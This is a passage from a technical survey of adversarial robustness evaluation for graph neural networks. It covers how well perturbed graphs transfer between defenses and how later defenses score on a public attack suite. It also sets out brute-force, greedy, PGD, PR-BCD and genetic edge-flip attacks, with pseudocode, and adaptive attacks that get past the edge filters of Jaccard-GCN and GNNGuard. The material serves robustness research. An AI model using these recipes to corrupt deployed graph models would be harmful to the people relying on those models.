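If the defense scores 78% on every graph, we can conclude much less, because each graph was an adaptive attack on the model it was made for but is only a transfer attack on a new defense. The comparison with the GCN also favours the new defense, since the suite contains graphs optimized against a GCN and none optimized against the new defense.

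How much this matters depends on how well attacks transfer between models. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest global attack against each of the eight models and tried it on all the others, for both poisoning and evasion. In 15 of the 16 cases, the attack built for a model was the strongest against it.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on Cora ML with their own trained copies of the models and got a less clear-cut result. The table gives each model's RAUC under the graphs made for it and under the most damaging set of graphs made for another model. A model that kept the GCN's clean accuracy at every budget would have an RAUC of 61%.

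| Model | Poisoning, own graphs | Poisoning, strongest other source | Evasion, own graphs | Evasion, strongest other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 15% | 11% (ProGNN) | 34% | 32% (RGCN) |
| Jaccard-GCN | 23% | 13% (GNNGuard) | 36% | 34% (GNNGuard) |
| SVD-GCN | 3% | 20% (ProGNN) | 2% | 30% (GNNGuard) |
| RGCN | 14% | 16% (ProGNN) | 31% | 34% (GCN) |
| ProGNN | 12% | 13% (Soft-Median-GDC) | not run | not run |
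| GNNGuard | 19% | 18% (ProGNN) | 37% | 41% (Jaccard-GCN) |
| GRAND | 21% | 20% (ProGNN) | 41% | 42% (GNNGuard and RGCN) |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 26% | 24% (RGCN) | 42% | 44% (GCN and RGCN) |

Here the graphs perturbed to attack a given model were the strongest against it in only 8 of 15 cases, although most of the differences are small. Different weights or settings in the retrained models could explain this, since an attack is fitted to one trained model or training run. If so, the suite is closer to a transfer attack when someone else runs it, even on the seven original defenses.

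The largest gap in the other direction is for Jaccard-GCN under poisoning, where the graphs built to attack GNNGuard do much more damage than those built to attack Jaccard-GCN itself. This makes sense because both defenses cut edges between dissimilar nodes, so much of what gets an attack past one also helps it get past the other. The suite should therefore be a fairly serious test of a new defense that resembles one of the seven.

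The suite can make a defense that resembles none of the others look more robust than it is, as SVD-GCN shows. If the suite had been published without the graphs made for SVD-GCN, that defense's lowest poisoning score from any single source would have been 20%, against 11% for the GCN. Under evasion, the two would have scored about the same, at 30% and 32%. A paper introducing SVD-GCN could then have reported better robustness to poisoning and no loss under evasion. Graphs designed around SVD-GCN's low-rank step reduce its scores to 3% and 2%.

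The graphs made for SVD-GCN do almost nothing to the other models. The GCN scores 55% under the poisoning graphs and 58% under the evasion ones, close to the 61% of a model that suffers no damage. A search for strong attacks on a GCN would therefore have missed them. Any new defense that passes the suite could still be vulnerable to an equally effective set of graphs.

### Pooling graphs from several sources

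In the poisoning columns, graphs made against ProGNN are the strongest transferred attack on five of the seven other models. In the 2022 study, Mujkanovic and colleagues also found ProGNN to be a strong source, and they tested whether combining sources would help. For each pair of sources, they took whichever attack was stronger against the model being tested. For poisoning, RGCN and ProGNN were the best pair, or very nearly the best, against every model. This pair left the GCN with an RAUC of 10%, and GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC with 12% each. SVD-GCN and GNNGuard were a poor pair, leaving the same three models at 22%, 28% and 32%.

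Most of the strength of the best pair comes from ProGNN. When ProGNN's graphs were combined with SVD-GCN's, which transfer badly, the three models still fell to 10%, 13% and 12%. Adding the graphs for Soft-Median-GDC to the RGCN and ProGNN pair helped only marginally. For evasion, the differences between pairs were smaller, and no set of three sources was clearly best.

For a quick check of a new defense against poisoning, the ProGNN and RGCN graphs are the ones to run first. If they remove the defense's lead over the GCN, the evaluator can stop. Otherwise, the other graphs are still worth running, since a new defense may share SVD-GCN's weakness. Transferred graphs can also serve as starting points for a gradient search. In 2022, the poisoning attacks on GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC were strong enough only when they started from a perturbation found on ProGNN, and not when they started from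 one found on a GCN.

### Later defenses on the suite

Several later papers have tested their proposed defenses on the suite, with good results. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, models a GNN as a dynamical system in which the node features and the adjacency matrix evolve together. It reports better results on the suite for its model, measured relative to a GCN, than for any other model it compared.

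The two defenses of Li and colleagues did even better. Their defense against poisoning, called self-training, first trains an MLP on the labelled nodes. Edge flips cannot affect this MLP. The MLP then assigns provisional labels to the test nodes for which its predictions are most confident. The defense then cuts the edges between training and test nodes and trains a GNN on the test nodes with their provisional labels.

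On Cora ML, self-training scored between 45% and 47% on the poisoning graphs from all eight sources. No other model scored above 39% on any of the poisoning graphs except those made for SVD-GCN. Self-training's score probably varies so little because the flips in all eight sets cluster around the training nodes, whereas self-training learns from the test nodes. The suite targets a diverse set of models, but the location of the flips varies much less.

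Li and colleagues' self-training defense comes close to the top of the scale, but they note that an attacker could get around it with a simple change, such as allowing flips only between test nodes. They conclude that future poisoning attacks need to take self-training into account.

GOOD-AT, their defense against evasion, trains a GCN on the clean graph and attacks it repeatedly with PGD. It then trains a set of small neural networks to tell the edges added by these attacks from the original ones. At test time, GOOD-AT deletes every edge that at least one of these detectors flags, and the GCN classifies the nodes using the remaining graph. GOOD-AT scored between 54% and 58% on the evasion graphs from every source.

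PGD produced almost all of the strongest evasion attacks in the 2022 study, usually with the tanh or the probability margin as the loss. GOOD-AT trains its detectors on edges from PGD with the tanh margin. The test graphs target different models, but they come largely from the same search method. The suite is therefore a weak test of how GOOD-AT would cope with edges from a different kind of search.

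Li and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on GOOD-AT. One used only edges that the detectors would miss, and the other added the detectors' output to the attack loss. They report that these attacks reduced GOOD-AT's robustness but were much weaker in general and had no effect on a plain GCN. From this they propose a trade-off in which edges that do more damage are easier to detect.

That may well be true of many attacks, but a weak effect on a GCN is poor evidence for it. The graphs made for SVD-GCN barely affect a GCN either, yet they are by far the most damaging graphs for SVD-GCN. The relevant measure is how far the defended model's accuracy falls.

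*GPromptShield* tests graph prompt tuning, which keeps the weights of a pre-trained GNN fixed and trains only small vectors, called prompts, that are added to the node features. With five labelled nodes per class, the better variant of GPromptShield kept between 63% and 66% accuracy on the suite's poisoning graphs, while GPPT, an earlier prompt method, fell to between 20% and 47% on the same pre-trained network. The better variant also gets provisional labels from an MLP, much as self-training does.

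Nobody had optimized these graphs against prompt tuning, although the paper describes them as adaptive attacks. It also used only the graphs made for SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, leaving out ProGNN and RGCN, the strongest pair of sources for poisoning. Five labels per class means 35 labelled papers on Cora ML, but the attacks were computed for a much larger training set, so some of the flips may be in the wrong place. The experiment compares prompt methods fairly because they all face the same damaged graphs, but it is a weak test of the worst case.

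### Two small graphs and a public test

Everything in the suite derives from two citation graphs with fewer than 2,500 nodes each. Both have text features, and most of their links join papers on the same topic. These conditions favour defenses that rely on similar neighbours, so the results are weak evidence of how such defenses would perform on graphs whose links mostly join different classes. The five splits don't remove this limitation, because they reuse the same papers and links.

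Models are also harder to tell apart on Citeseer. Li and colleagues calculated that a model that kept the GCN's clean accuracy at every budget would score 22% there, compared with 61% on Cora ML. The links add less to accuracy on Citeseer, so corrupting them does less damage. Most of the suite's attacks and defenses don't scale to larger graphs, so more computing time alone wouldn't be enough to extend its approach to them.

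The suite is also public and never changes, so a developer who chooses a filter threshold by its score on the suite is fitting the defense to these particular flips, even if unintentionally. The score can then improve while worst-case robustness stays the same. Choosing all the settings on one split and reporting results on the other four exposes settings that only suit one set of training nodes, but not settings that suit the suite's attacks, because the same methods produced the graphs for every split. Detecting those settings requires a new attack on the finished defense.

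### Brute force for a single target

The suite's budgets are percentages of all the edges, so it tests global robustness. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used a search simple enough to run on almost any defense. It tries each candidate flip on the defended model, keeps the one that raises the attack loss most, and starts again from the changed graph:

```
Input: defended model f, adjacency matrix A, features X,
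       target node i, its label y, budget Δ

repeat Δ times:
    for each node pair that includes i or a neighbour of i:
        A' = A with this pair flipped
        if f(A', X) misclassifies node i:
            return A'
        compute the attack loss of f(A', X) at node i
    A = the A' with the highest attack loss
return A
```

The search needs only the model's output, so it is unaffected by a hard filter, sorting step or threshold that may leave a gradient attack without a useful gradient. Each trial runs the whole defended model, including any step that cleans the graph, so the search skips flips that the defense would remove because they gain nothing. The attack therefore adapts to the defense without any work by the evaluator.

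Restricting the candidates to pairs near the target keeps the number of model evaluations manageable. If the target has $d$ neighbours and the graph has $n$ nodes, each flip has roughly $n(d+1)$ candidates, so a budget of $\Delta$ flips takes on the order of $\Delta n d$ evaluations. For a paper with four neighbours in Cora ML, the first flip takes at most 12,410 evaluations, and a budget of four flips takes about 50,000. Local budgets usually grow with the degree, so the number of evaluations grows roughly with the square of the degree. A paper with 20 neighbours and a budget of 20 flips needs about a million evaluations.

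All the models in the 2022 study pass information along the links twice, so most of the flips that can affect a target involve the target itself or one of its neighbours. In the toy graph from the beginning, however, adding the link 1–5 also shifts the result for paper 3, although it touches neither paper 3 nor its only neighbour, paper 2. Mujkanovic and colleagues left such flips out of their search because they doubted that one would ever be the strongest available.

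With a budget of one flip, the search tries every candidate, so if it fails, no single flip among the candidates can break the target. A failed gradient attack can't show this. The guarantee doesn't hold for larger budgets, because the search never undoes a flip and can miss a pair of flips that have a large effect only in combination.

### How often brute force won

For each target node, the 2022 study recorded which attack broke it with the fewest flips, comparing brute force with a one-step gradient attack, PGD and Nettack. Brute force was often the strongest, with PGD close behind, and PGD or Nettack did better only against some of the defenses. For most targets, however, several attacks tied for the fewest flips. The gradient attacks therefore did about as well as brute force on these models, but they needed more tuning.

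Brute force had less of an advantage in poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran all the local attacks as evasion attacks and then retrained the model on the resulting graphs. The brute-force search had tested its flips on one fixed set of weights, and some of those flips presumably mattered less once retraining had changed the weights.

The results for Nettack show why querying the real model helps. Nettack chooses its flips using a simplified GCN with no nonlinear step, and many of the defenses withstood it. Giving Nettack the defended model's weights rarely made it stronger, because the simplified GCN still lacked the defense. Adapting its search to the defense, for example by ignoring the edges that Jaccard-GCN deletes, made it much stronger.

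Brute force runs the real model thousands of times, which can take too much compute. The 2022 study left it out for Soft-Median-GDC for this reason. Every time the graph changes, that defense recomputes a form of PageRank, a measure of how strongly nodes are connected through random walks. For models that are faster to run, brute force is also a useful check on a gradient attack. If it breaks many targets that PGD cannot break with the same budget, there is probably a problem with the gradients or PGD's settings.

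Local tests can also confirm or correct the findings of global ones. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) ran adaptive local evasion attacks on several of the 2022 defenses and on two other robust models, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, again using Cora ML and Citeseer. Only Soft-Median-GDC, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were noticeably more robust than a GCN, and even their accuracy collapsed as the attack budget grew.

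Brute force in this form is infeasible for global attacks. Every pair of nodes is a candidate, so a 15% budget on Cora ML would require about 2.3 billion evaluations. *EvA* (2025) replaces the exhaustive search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of perturbed graphs, combines and alters the better ones, and discards the rest. The algorithm minimizes accuracy directly, so it needs neither gradients nor a smooth substitute for the number of errors. *EvA* reports that it outperformed PRBCD, a leading gradient-based attack, by a large margin. If that holds across defenses, a global test without gradients could serve as a serious attack as well as a first check.

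## Searching for edge flips with gradients on a fixed model

Brute force is too slow for a global attack, but a gradient can estimate the effect of every possible flip at once, with about as much compute as one training step. In an evasion attack the weights stay fixed, so the attacker only has to differentiate through the model's prediction.

### One gradient for all pairs

The fast gradient attack (FGA) treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that can vary continuously. It computes $G_{ij} = \partial \ell_{\text{attack}} / \partial A_{ij}$, the rate at which the attack loss rises as the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets stronger. A flip changes an absent link by $+1$ and an existing link by $-1$, so the estimated gain from a flip is

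$$\text{gain}_{ij} \approx G_{ij} \cdot (1 - 2A_{ij}).$$

*The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies attacks on how well a GNN's confidence matches its accuracy, uses the same product of gradient and edge change. An absent link with a positive gradient is a candidate for addition, and an existing link with a negative gradient is a candidate for removal. The other two combinations are useless because the attacker can't add a link that already exists or remove one that doesn't. In an undirected graph, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ are the same link, so the attacker sums their gradients.

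In the toy graph from the beginning, let the attack loss be paper 1's biology score minus its machine-learning score. The loss is $-0.354$ before the attack, and the prediction changes once it is above zero.

| Flip | Gradient | Change in the link | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1–5 | $+0.588$ | $+1$ | $+0.588$ | $+0.398$ |
| Remove 1–2 | $-0.221$ | $-1$ | $+0.221$ | $+0.354$ |
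| Add 1–3 | $-0.412$ | $+1$ | $-0.412$ | $-0.268$ |

The estimates rank the three flips correctly, but their sizes are inaccurate. The estimated gain from adding 1–5 is too high by almost half, and the estimated gain from removing 1–2 is too low by more than a third. These errors arise because the gradient is the slope at the current graph, while a flip changes an adjacency entry all the way from 0 to 1 or back, and the normalization changes along the way.

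FGA flips the $\Delta$ pairs with the highest estimated gains at once, so it also ignores how the flips affect each other. *EvA* gives an example in which flipping either of two edges alone lowers the loss but flipping both raises it, and reports that this happens for many edges. FGA is still a good first attack to write because it needs only one gradient, which is why Mujkanovic and colleagues used it to develop their attack on SVD-GCN.

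### Greedy search and Nettack

An attacker can flip one edge, recompute the gradient on the changed graph, and repeat until the budget runs out. This is usually stronger than choosing every flip from a single gradient. *The Confidence Trap* describes FGA in the repeated form, whereas the 2022 study used a single gradient, so results reported for "FGA" could come from either version.

Nettack is also greedy, but its simplified GCN lets it avoid gradients. Without the nonlinear step between the two layers, the model reduces to

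$$Z = \hat A^2 X W, \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2},$$

where $W$ combines the weights of both layers. With $W$ fixed, a flip affects the scores $Z$ only through $\hat A^2$. Nettack can therefore calculate the exact effect of each candidate on the target's margin, flip the best one, and start again. The calculation is exact only for the simplified model, though.

A single run of a greedy attack with 760 flips also produces an attack for every smaller budget, because the evaluator can stop after any number of flips. But like brute force, a greedy attack can't undo an early choice. Suppose the budget is two flips, and flip A gains 0.5 alone while B and C gain 0.4 each. If A gains 0.9 together with either B or C, but B and C together gain 1.1, the greedy attack picks A first and can no longer reach the best pair.

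### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves every choice open until the end. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave each pair of nodes a flip weight $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The relaxed graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ s, \qquad C_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the link is absent} \\ -1 & \text{if it exists,} \end{cases}$$

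where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A weight of 0.3 on an absent link creates a link of strength 0.3, and the same weight on an existing link weakens it to 0.7. $C$ takes care of the sign, so a positive gradient with respect to $s_{ij}$ always favours the flip.

Each iteration takes a gradient step and then projects the result back into the budget:

$$a = s^{(t-1)} + \eta_t \nabla_s\, \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(A + C \circ s^{(t-1)}, X),\, y\big)$$

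$$s^{(t)} = \begin{cases} \text{clip}(a) & \text{if the clipped weights sum to at most } \Delta \\ \text{clip}(a - \mu) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$\eta_t$ is the step size, and "clip" raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. The sum counts each pair of nodes once. $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the weights sum to exactly $\Delta$. Xu and colleagues proved that this projection gives the closest point to $a$ within the budget.

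For example, suppose there are four candidate flips, the budget is 1, and a gradient step has produced the weights 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. They sum to 2.2, which is 1.2 too many. Subtracting 0.3 from each would give 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and $-0.1$, but clipping the last one to zero leaves a sum of 1.1. The right value is $\mu = 1/3$:

| Flip | After the gradient step | After subtracting 1/3 | After clipping |
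|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.2 | $-0.133$ | 0 |
| Sum | 2.2 | | 1 |

With millions of pairs, an attacker finds $\mu$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing it. In the example, the interval initially runs from 0 to 0.9. The first guess, 0.45, leaves a sum of 0.70, which is too low. The next guess, 0.225, leaves 1.325, which is too high, and the third, 0.3375, already leaves 0.9875.

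The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight, so a flip keeps its weight only if its gradient keeps increasing it. Unlike in greedy search, a flip that looked good after 10 steps can be back at zero after 50, and another can take its place.

### From weights to a legal graph

The final weights are fractions, but a real link either exists or doesn't. Xu and colleagues treat each weight as the probability of making that flip and draw complete sets of flips at random. The projection only guarantees that the *expected* number of flips is within the budget. In the example, 26% of draws contain no flips, 50% contain one, and 24% contain two or more, which is illegal. With hundreds of fractional weights that use up the whole budget, close to half of the draws can be illegal.

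In their experiments, Xu and colleagues made 20 draws and kept the strongest one that respected the budget. The 2022 study used 100 draws that all respected it. If the attacker simply throws away illegal draws, collecting 100 legal ones in the example takes about 132 attempts. The attacker then runs the model on each legal graph and keeps the one with the highest attack loss. The whole procedure looks like this:

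```
Input: defended model f, adjacency matrix A, features X, labels y,
       budget Δ, steps T, step size η, number of draws K

s = zeros, or the flips found by an attack on another model
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the attack loss at A + C∘s with respect to s
    s = project(s + η g, Δ)
draw sets of flips with probabilities s
    until K of them have at most Δ flips
return the perturbed graph with the highest attack loss
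```

Mujkanovic and colleagues also changed the starting point in 2022. They found that starting from zero weights could cause convergence problems, so they sometimes started from a perturbed graph that they had computed for a different model.

Even with many draws, the best legal graph can have a lower attack loss than the relaxed one. In the toy graph, the best single flip adds the link 1–5 and raises the loss to $+0.045$. But if the attacker adds 1–5 and 1–6 at half strength each, which also uses a total budget of 1, the loss reaches $+0.076$. Splitting the weight raises the loss under this normalization because paper 1 then has two new neighbours, each with a lower degree than a full link would give it. If the model changed its prediction only when the lead reached 0.06, the relaxed attack would appear to succeed while every legal attack failed.

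This difference is called the relaxation gap. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring it, which only requires comparing the attack loss on the relaxed graph with the loss on the final discrete graph. If the relaxed loss is high and the discrete loss is low, more gradient steps may only widen the gap, so the evaluator should try more draws or a different search. The accuracy curve must use the discrete graph.

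### Tuning the search

Against the plain GCN, the 2022 study used 200 steps, 100 draws and a base learning rate of 0.1. Xu and colleagues also used 200 steps, but with a step size of $200/\sqrt{t}$, which falls from 200 to about 14. These step sizes are hard to compare without knowing the scale of each loss. For example, summing the loss over 1,000 nodes instead of averaging it makes every gradient 1,000 times larger.

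The total weight is a useful check on the step size. If the weights still add up to much less than the budget after the last step, the steps were probably too small, and the sampled graphs will contain too few flips. If the loss jumps up and down and weights keep switching between 0 and 1, the steps are probably too large. Geisler and colleagues keep the weights from the iteration with the highest loss rather than the last one, in case the search gets worse towards the end.

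Clipping gradients can stabilize the search when a few very large ones dominate each step. Division by tiny numbers inside the defense can produce bad gradients, which Mujkanovic and colleagues usually fixed by setting a minimum value for the denominator. Random restarts help when the search gets stuck at a low loss, as PGD sometimes did on ProGNN. Starting from a perturbation that worked well against a GCN strengthened the evasion attack on Soft-Median-GDC.

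The evaluator should retune the attack for each defense, since settings that suit a GCN may be poor for a model with a different architecture, and a badly tuned attack makes a defense look more robust than it is.

### Which attack was strongest

The first comparison favoured PGD. Xu and colleagues attacked a GCN with fixed weights, allowing 5% of the edges, and measured the share of test papers it misclassified:

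| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with a clipped margin | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE is a simple heuristic that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, without using gradients. Metattack did worse than the greedy search because it optimizes for a model that will be retrained, and the attacked model was not retrained.

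*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) overstates the case when it describes relaxed gradient solvers as proved to be much better than the classical greedy method. In Geisler and colleagues' comparison of losses on a GCN, greedy search with masked cross-entropy slightly outperformed PGD, so much of PGD's early lead over greedy search may have come from the choice of loss. PGD did better when they transferred the same graphs to SVD-GCN, where accuracy was 71.9% after PGD and 75.1% after greedy search.

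PGD had few strong alternatives among the 2022 study's global evasion attacks. One-step FGA was weak against every defense except SVD-GCN, and Metattack and Meta-PGD were designed for poisoning and unsuited to evasion. The study did not include an attack designed for evasion that flips one edge at a time and recomputes the gradient on the fixed model after each flip. An evaluator with time for a second gradient attack should probably choose this kind, with masked cross-entropy as the loss.

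PGD probably lost its lead to brute force in the local attacks because the budget was only a few flips. An attacker can then test each flip exactly, so an approximate search offers little advantage.

### Memory on larger graphs

PGD stores a weight and a gradient for every pair of nodes, including the pairs without a link, because any of them might be the next flip. A sparse graph doesn't help, since almost all the candidates are absent links. Geisler and colleagues calculated how much memory the adjacency matrix alone needs at four bytes per entry:

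| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.2 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

(They counted about 2,800 nodes in Cora ML, while the version in the 2022 study has 2,485.) An attack needs several matrices of this size, so even PubMed takes around 20 GB.

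Their solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), runs PGD on a small random sample of the pairs and keeps replacing the unpromising ones:

1. Draw a block of $b$ random node pairs and set their flip weights to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these weights and project them into the budget. All other pairs stay as they are.
3. Replace the pairs whose weight is zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block has positive weights, replace the half with the lowest weights instead.
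4. Repeat the last two steps for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining weights with a decreasing step size.
5. Draw the final graph in the same way as for PGD.

The extra memory grows with $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes. PR-BCD needs a block larger than the budget to hold enough flips. A greedy version, GR-BCD, permanently flips the highest-ranked pairs in each block, so it doesn't need a block larger than the budget and can handle even larger graphs. On Cora ML, GR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 62.2%, compared with 64.5% for PR-BCD.

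Sampling weakens the attack surprisingly little. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as PGD for a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on large graphs, but more iterations could make up for a small block. Presumably many flips do almost the same damage, so the attacker only needs to find enough good ones. On the arXiv graph, training a model for 500 rounds and attacking it for another 500 took less than two minutes in total.

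PR-BCD also works for local attacks. Geisler and colleagues compared it with SGA, an attack that saves memory by searching a small subgraph with a simplified linear model. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PR-BCD broke 92% of the targets on a GCN and SGA broke 58%. They attribute the difference partly to SGA searching only a subgraph and partly to it using a different model from the one under attack. So even on an undefended GCN, attacking the real model can be much more effective.

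### An adaptive attack on the arXiv graph

Mujkanovic and colleagues used PR-BCD for the only experiment on a large graph in their 2022 study. Most of the seven defenses don't run at that size, so the team built a simple one, Cosine-GCN, and tested it on the arXiv graph. Cosine-GCN works like Jaccard-GCN but filters edges by cosine similarity, because the papers in this graph have continuous features instead of word lists.

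The search used blocks of one million node pairs, replaced pairs for 200 rounds, and then fine-tuned the best block for another 50. The graph has about 14 billion pairs, so a block contains roughly one in 14,000 of them, and the whole search can have tried at most about 1.4%. The budget went up to 1.5% of the edges, or roughly 17,000 flips. The poisoning attack reused the graphs from the evasion attack as training data for new models.

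Cosine-GCN was somewhat more robust than a GCN under a non-adaptive attack but slightly less robust under the adaptive attack. The experiment used a single random seed, so the GCN's small lead under the adaptive attack may be noise. The loss of Cosine-GCN's advantage is the more important result, since it matches what happened to Jaccard-GCN on the small graphs.

### Large-scale attacks since 2022

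PR-BCD is still a common choice. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds its own attacks on it, and the 2026 benchmark includes it as a standard method. Yet some defense papers use much weaker tests on large graphs. *RGDM* tests its defense on arXiv and a Reddit graph with an improved version of DICE, on the grounds that Metattack, Nettack and PGD don't scale to graphs that large. On arXiv with a 10% budget, the defense improves a GCN's accuracy by 2.25%.

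The three attacks don't scale, but PR-BCD does, and it was already available. In Geisler and colleagues' local experiments on graphs with 2.4 million and 111 million nodes, PR-BCD substantially outperformed ordinary DICE. The improved version of DICE may be stronger, but the result is weak evidence about RGDM's worst case.

*EvA*, the genetic algorithm from 2025, is the strongest challenge to gradient-based attacks. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. It needs little memory because it stores only the list of flips in each candidate graph, but it has to run the model on every candidate. It also benefits more than PR-BCD from extra computing power. EvA grew stronger with more candidate graphs, while PR-BCD barely improved as its block size rose from 500 to 4 million.

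On large graphs, EvA divides the attacked nodes into groups and attacks them one after another, each with its own share of the budget. This improved its result on arXiv by at least 8% but didn't help on Cora ML. Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD stronger on large graphs without using more memory, so an evaluator who already has a gradient attack can easily add this step.

EvA's comparison uses models trained without the test nodes, whereas the 2022 study trained its models on the whole clean graph, so the 11% gap may not apply to the earlier results. Still, a gap this large suggests that a gradient attack can stop improving well before it finds the most damaging graph. When PR-BCD levels off, an evaluator with spare computing time should run a search like EvA instead of trying larger blocks.

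*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compared six established local attacks and a simple baseline in 2026, using 50 targets on each of several data splits. With a single flip, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 32.1% of the targets on Cora, followed by Nettack at 29.6%, PGD at 29.3% and FGA at 27.9%. The standard deviations were around four points, so these results don't establish a clear ranking. The benchmark left out brute force, an obvious reference for a budget of one flip.

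Against GNNGuard, every attack in the same test caused the model to misclassify between 6% and 9% of the targets. These attacks were transferred from surrogate models, so the low rates are weak evidence about the worst case. Running PR-BCD directly on defended models gave only marginally different results from the surrogate version. The defenses may hold up, or their filters may have left PR-BCD without useful gradients. Distinguishing the two requires examining how each defense handles the edges the attacker wants to add.

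## Getting past components that filter or down-weight edges

The gradient for a candidate edge can be zero for two reasons. The defense may delete the edge no matter what else the attacker does, in which case the search can safely ignore it. Or the edge would do damage, but the gradient doesn't reflect this because of a hard step inside the defense, such as a threshold.

How the attacker should handle a filter depends on whether edge flips can influence its decision. If they can't, the attacker should keep the filter unchanged during the search. If they can, the attacker usually has to replace the filter with something smoother, or leave it out, until the search is over.

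### Jaccard-GCN

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, designed this filter after looking at the edges that existing attacks changed. One of their targets in Cora ML had three neighbours. Nettack removed the target's link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

The Jaccard coefficient of two papers $u$ and $v$ is

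$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that both papers contain, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the words that only $u$ or only $v$ contains. For the word sets {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, the papers share one word, two words appear only in the first and one only in the second, so $J = 1/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.25$. Jaccard-GCN deletes an edge if its coefficient is at or below the threshold.

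A structure attack can't change the words, so it can't change any coefficient. Let $K_{ij}$ be 1 if the pair passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The GCN then receives $B = A' \circ K$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A'_{ij}} = K_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial B_{ij}}.$$

The gradient is exactly zero for every node pair that fails the filter, which is correct because adding or removing such an edge doesn't affect the GCN. If PGD starts from zero weights, the weights of these pairs stay at zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore didn't have to adapt their gradient attacks to this defense.

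This only works if the gradient passes through the filter. If the code filters the graph in a separate step before the model runs, an attacker who differentiates with respect to $B$ instead of $A'$ loses the factor $K_{ij}$, and the search treats deleted edges as useful. Multiplying the gradient by $K$ fixes this.

Nettack's simplified GCN doesn't contain the filter, so Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted Nettack to node pairs that pass the filter. They restricted the brute-force attack in the same way, but only to save time.

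They also ran the attacks without masking, and these did less damage to Jaccard-GCN in both the global and local tests. For example, if a third of the 253 flips in a 5% attack on Cora ML joined papers with no common words, 84 flips would have no effect.

The filter is also very permissive. The 2022 study set the threshold to 0 for both the original and tuned versions of the defense, so the filter keeps an edge if its two papers share at least one of the 1,433 words. Wu and colleagues had also used 0. They observed that a clean graph contains few edges with a coefficient of 0, and deleting them hardly changed the GCN's clean accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer.

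Other code uses other values. DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples*, part of the documentation of a widely used library of graph attacks and defenses, sets the threshold to 0.03. Two papers with 20 words each that share one word have a coefficient of $1/39 \approx 0.026$, so their edge survives at a threshold of 0 but not at 0.03. The attacker has to build the mask from the threshold of the model under test. (A higher threshold leaves fewer edges to attack with, but it also deletes more genuine citations.)

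Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 target papers in Cora ML. After Nettack, the GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly without the filter and 60% with it. Three other attacks gave similar results, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the defense works regardless of the attack. But all four attacks selected edges without accounting for the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to get a first adaptive attack working.

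The same mask works for Cosine-GCN because its features are fixed too. The mask would not be enough if the attacker could also change words, since adding one shared word would get an edge past a threshold of 0.

### GNNGuard

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, introduced, repeats its filtering before every layer. The published design includes a small trained function that decides which edges to prune. The released code has this function switched off and uses a fixed cut-off instead. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked the version in the code, which works as follows before layer $l$:

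1. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair's hidden vectors, $C_{ij} = \dfrac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$, where $H$ is the output of the previous layer.
2. Weight each edge by its similarity and cut the edge if the similarity is below 0.1: $S_{ij} = A'_{ij}\, C_{ij}\, \mathbb{1}[C_{ij} \ge 0.1]$. The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
3. Rescale each row to sum to 1: $\Gamma_{ij} = S_{ij}/s_i$ with $s_i = \sum_j S_{ij}$. If $s_i$ is below a small constant $\varepsilon$, use 1 in its place.
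4. Give each node a link to itself with weight $1/(1 + d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the number of nonzero entries in its row, and replace every nonzero entry by its exponential. Call the result $\hat\Gamma^{(l)}$.
5. Mix the result with the previous layer's weights: $\Omega^{(l)} = \beta\,\Omega^{(l-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\Gamma^{(l)}$, where training sets $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

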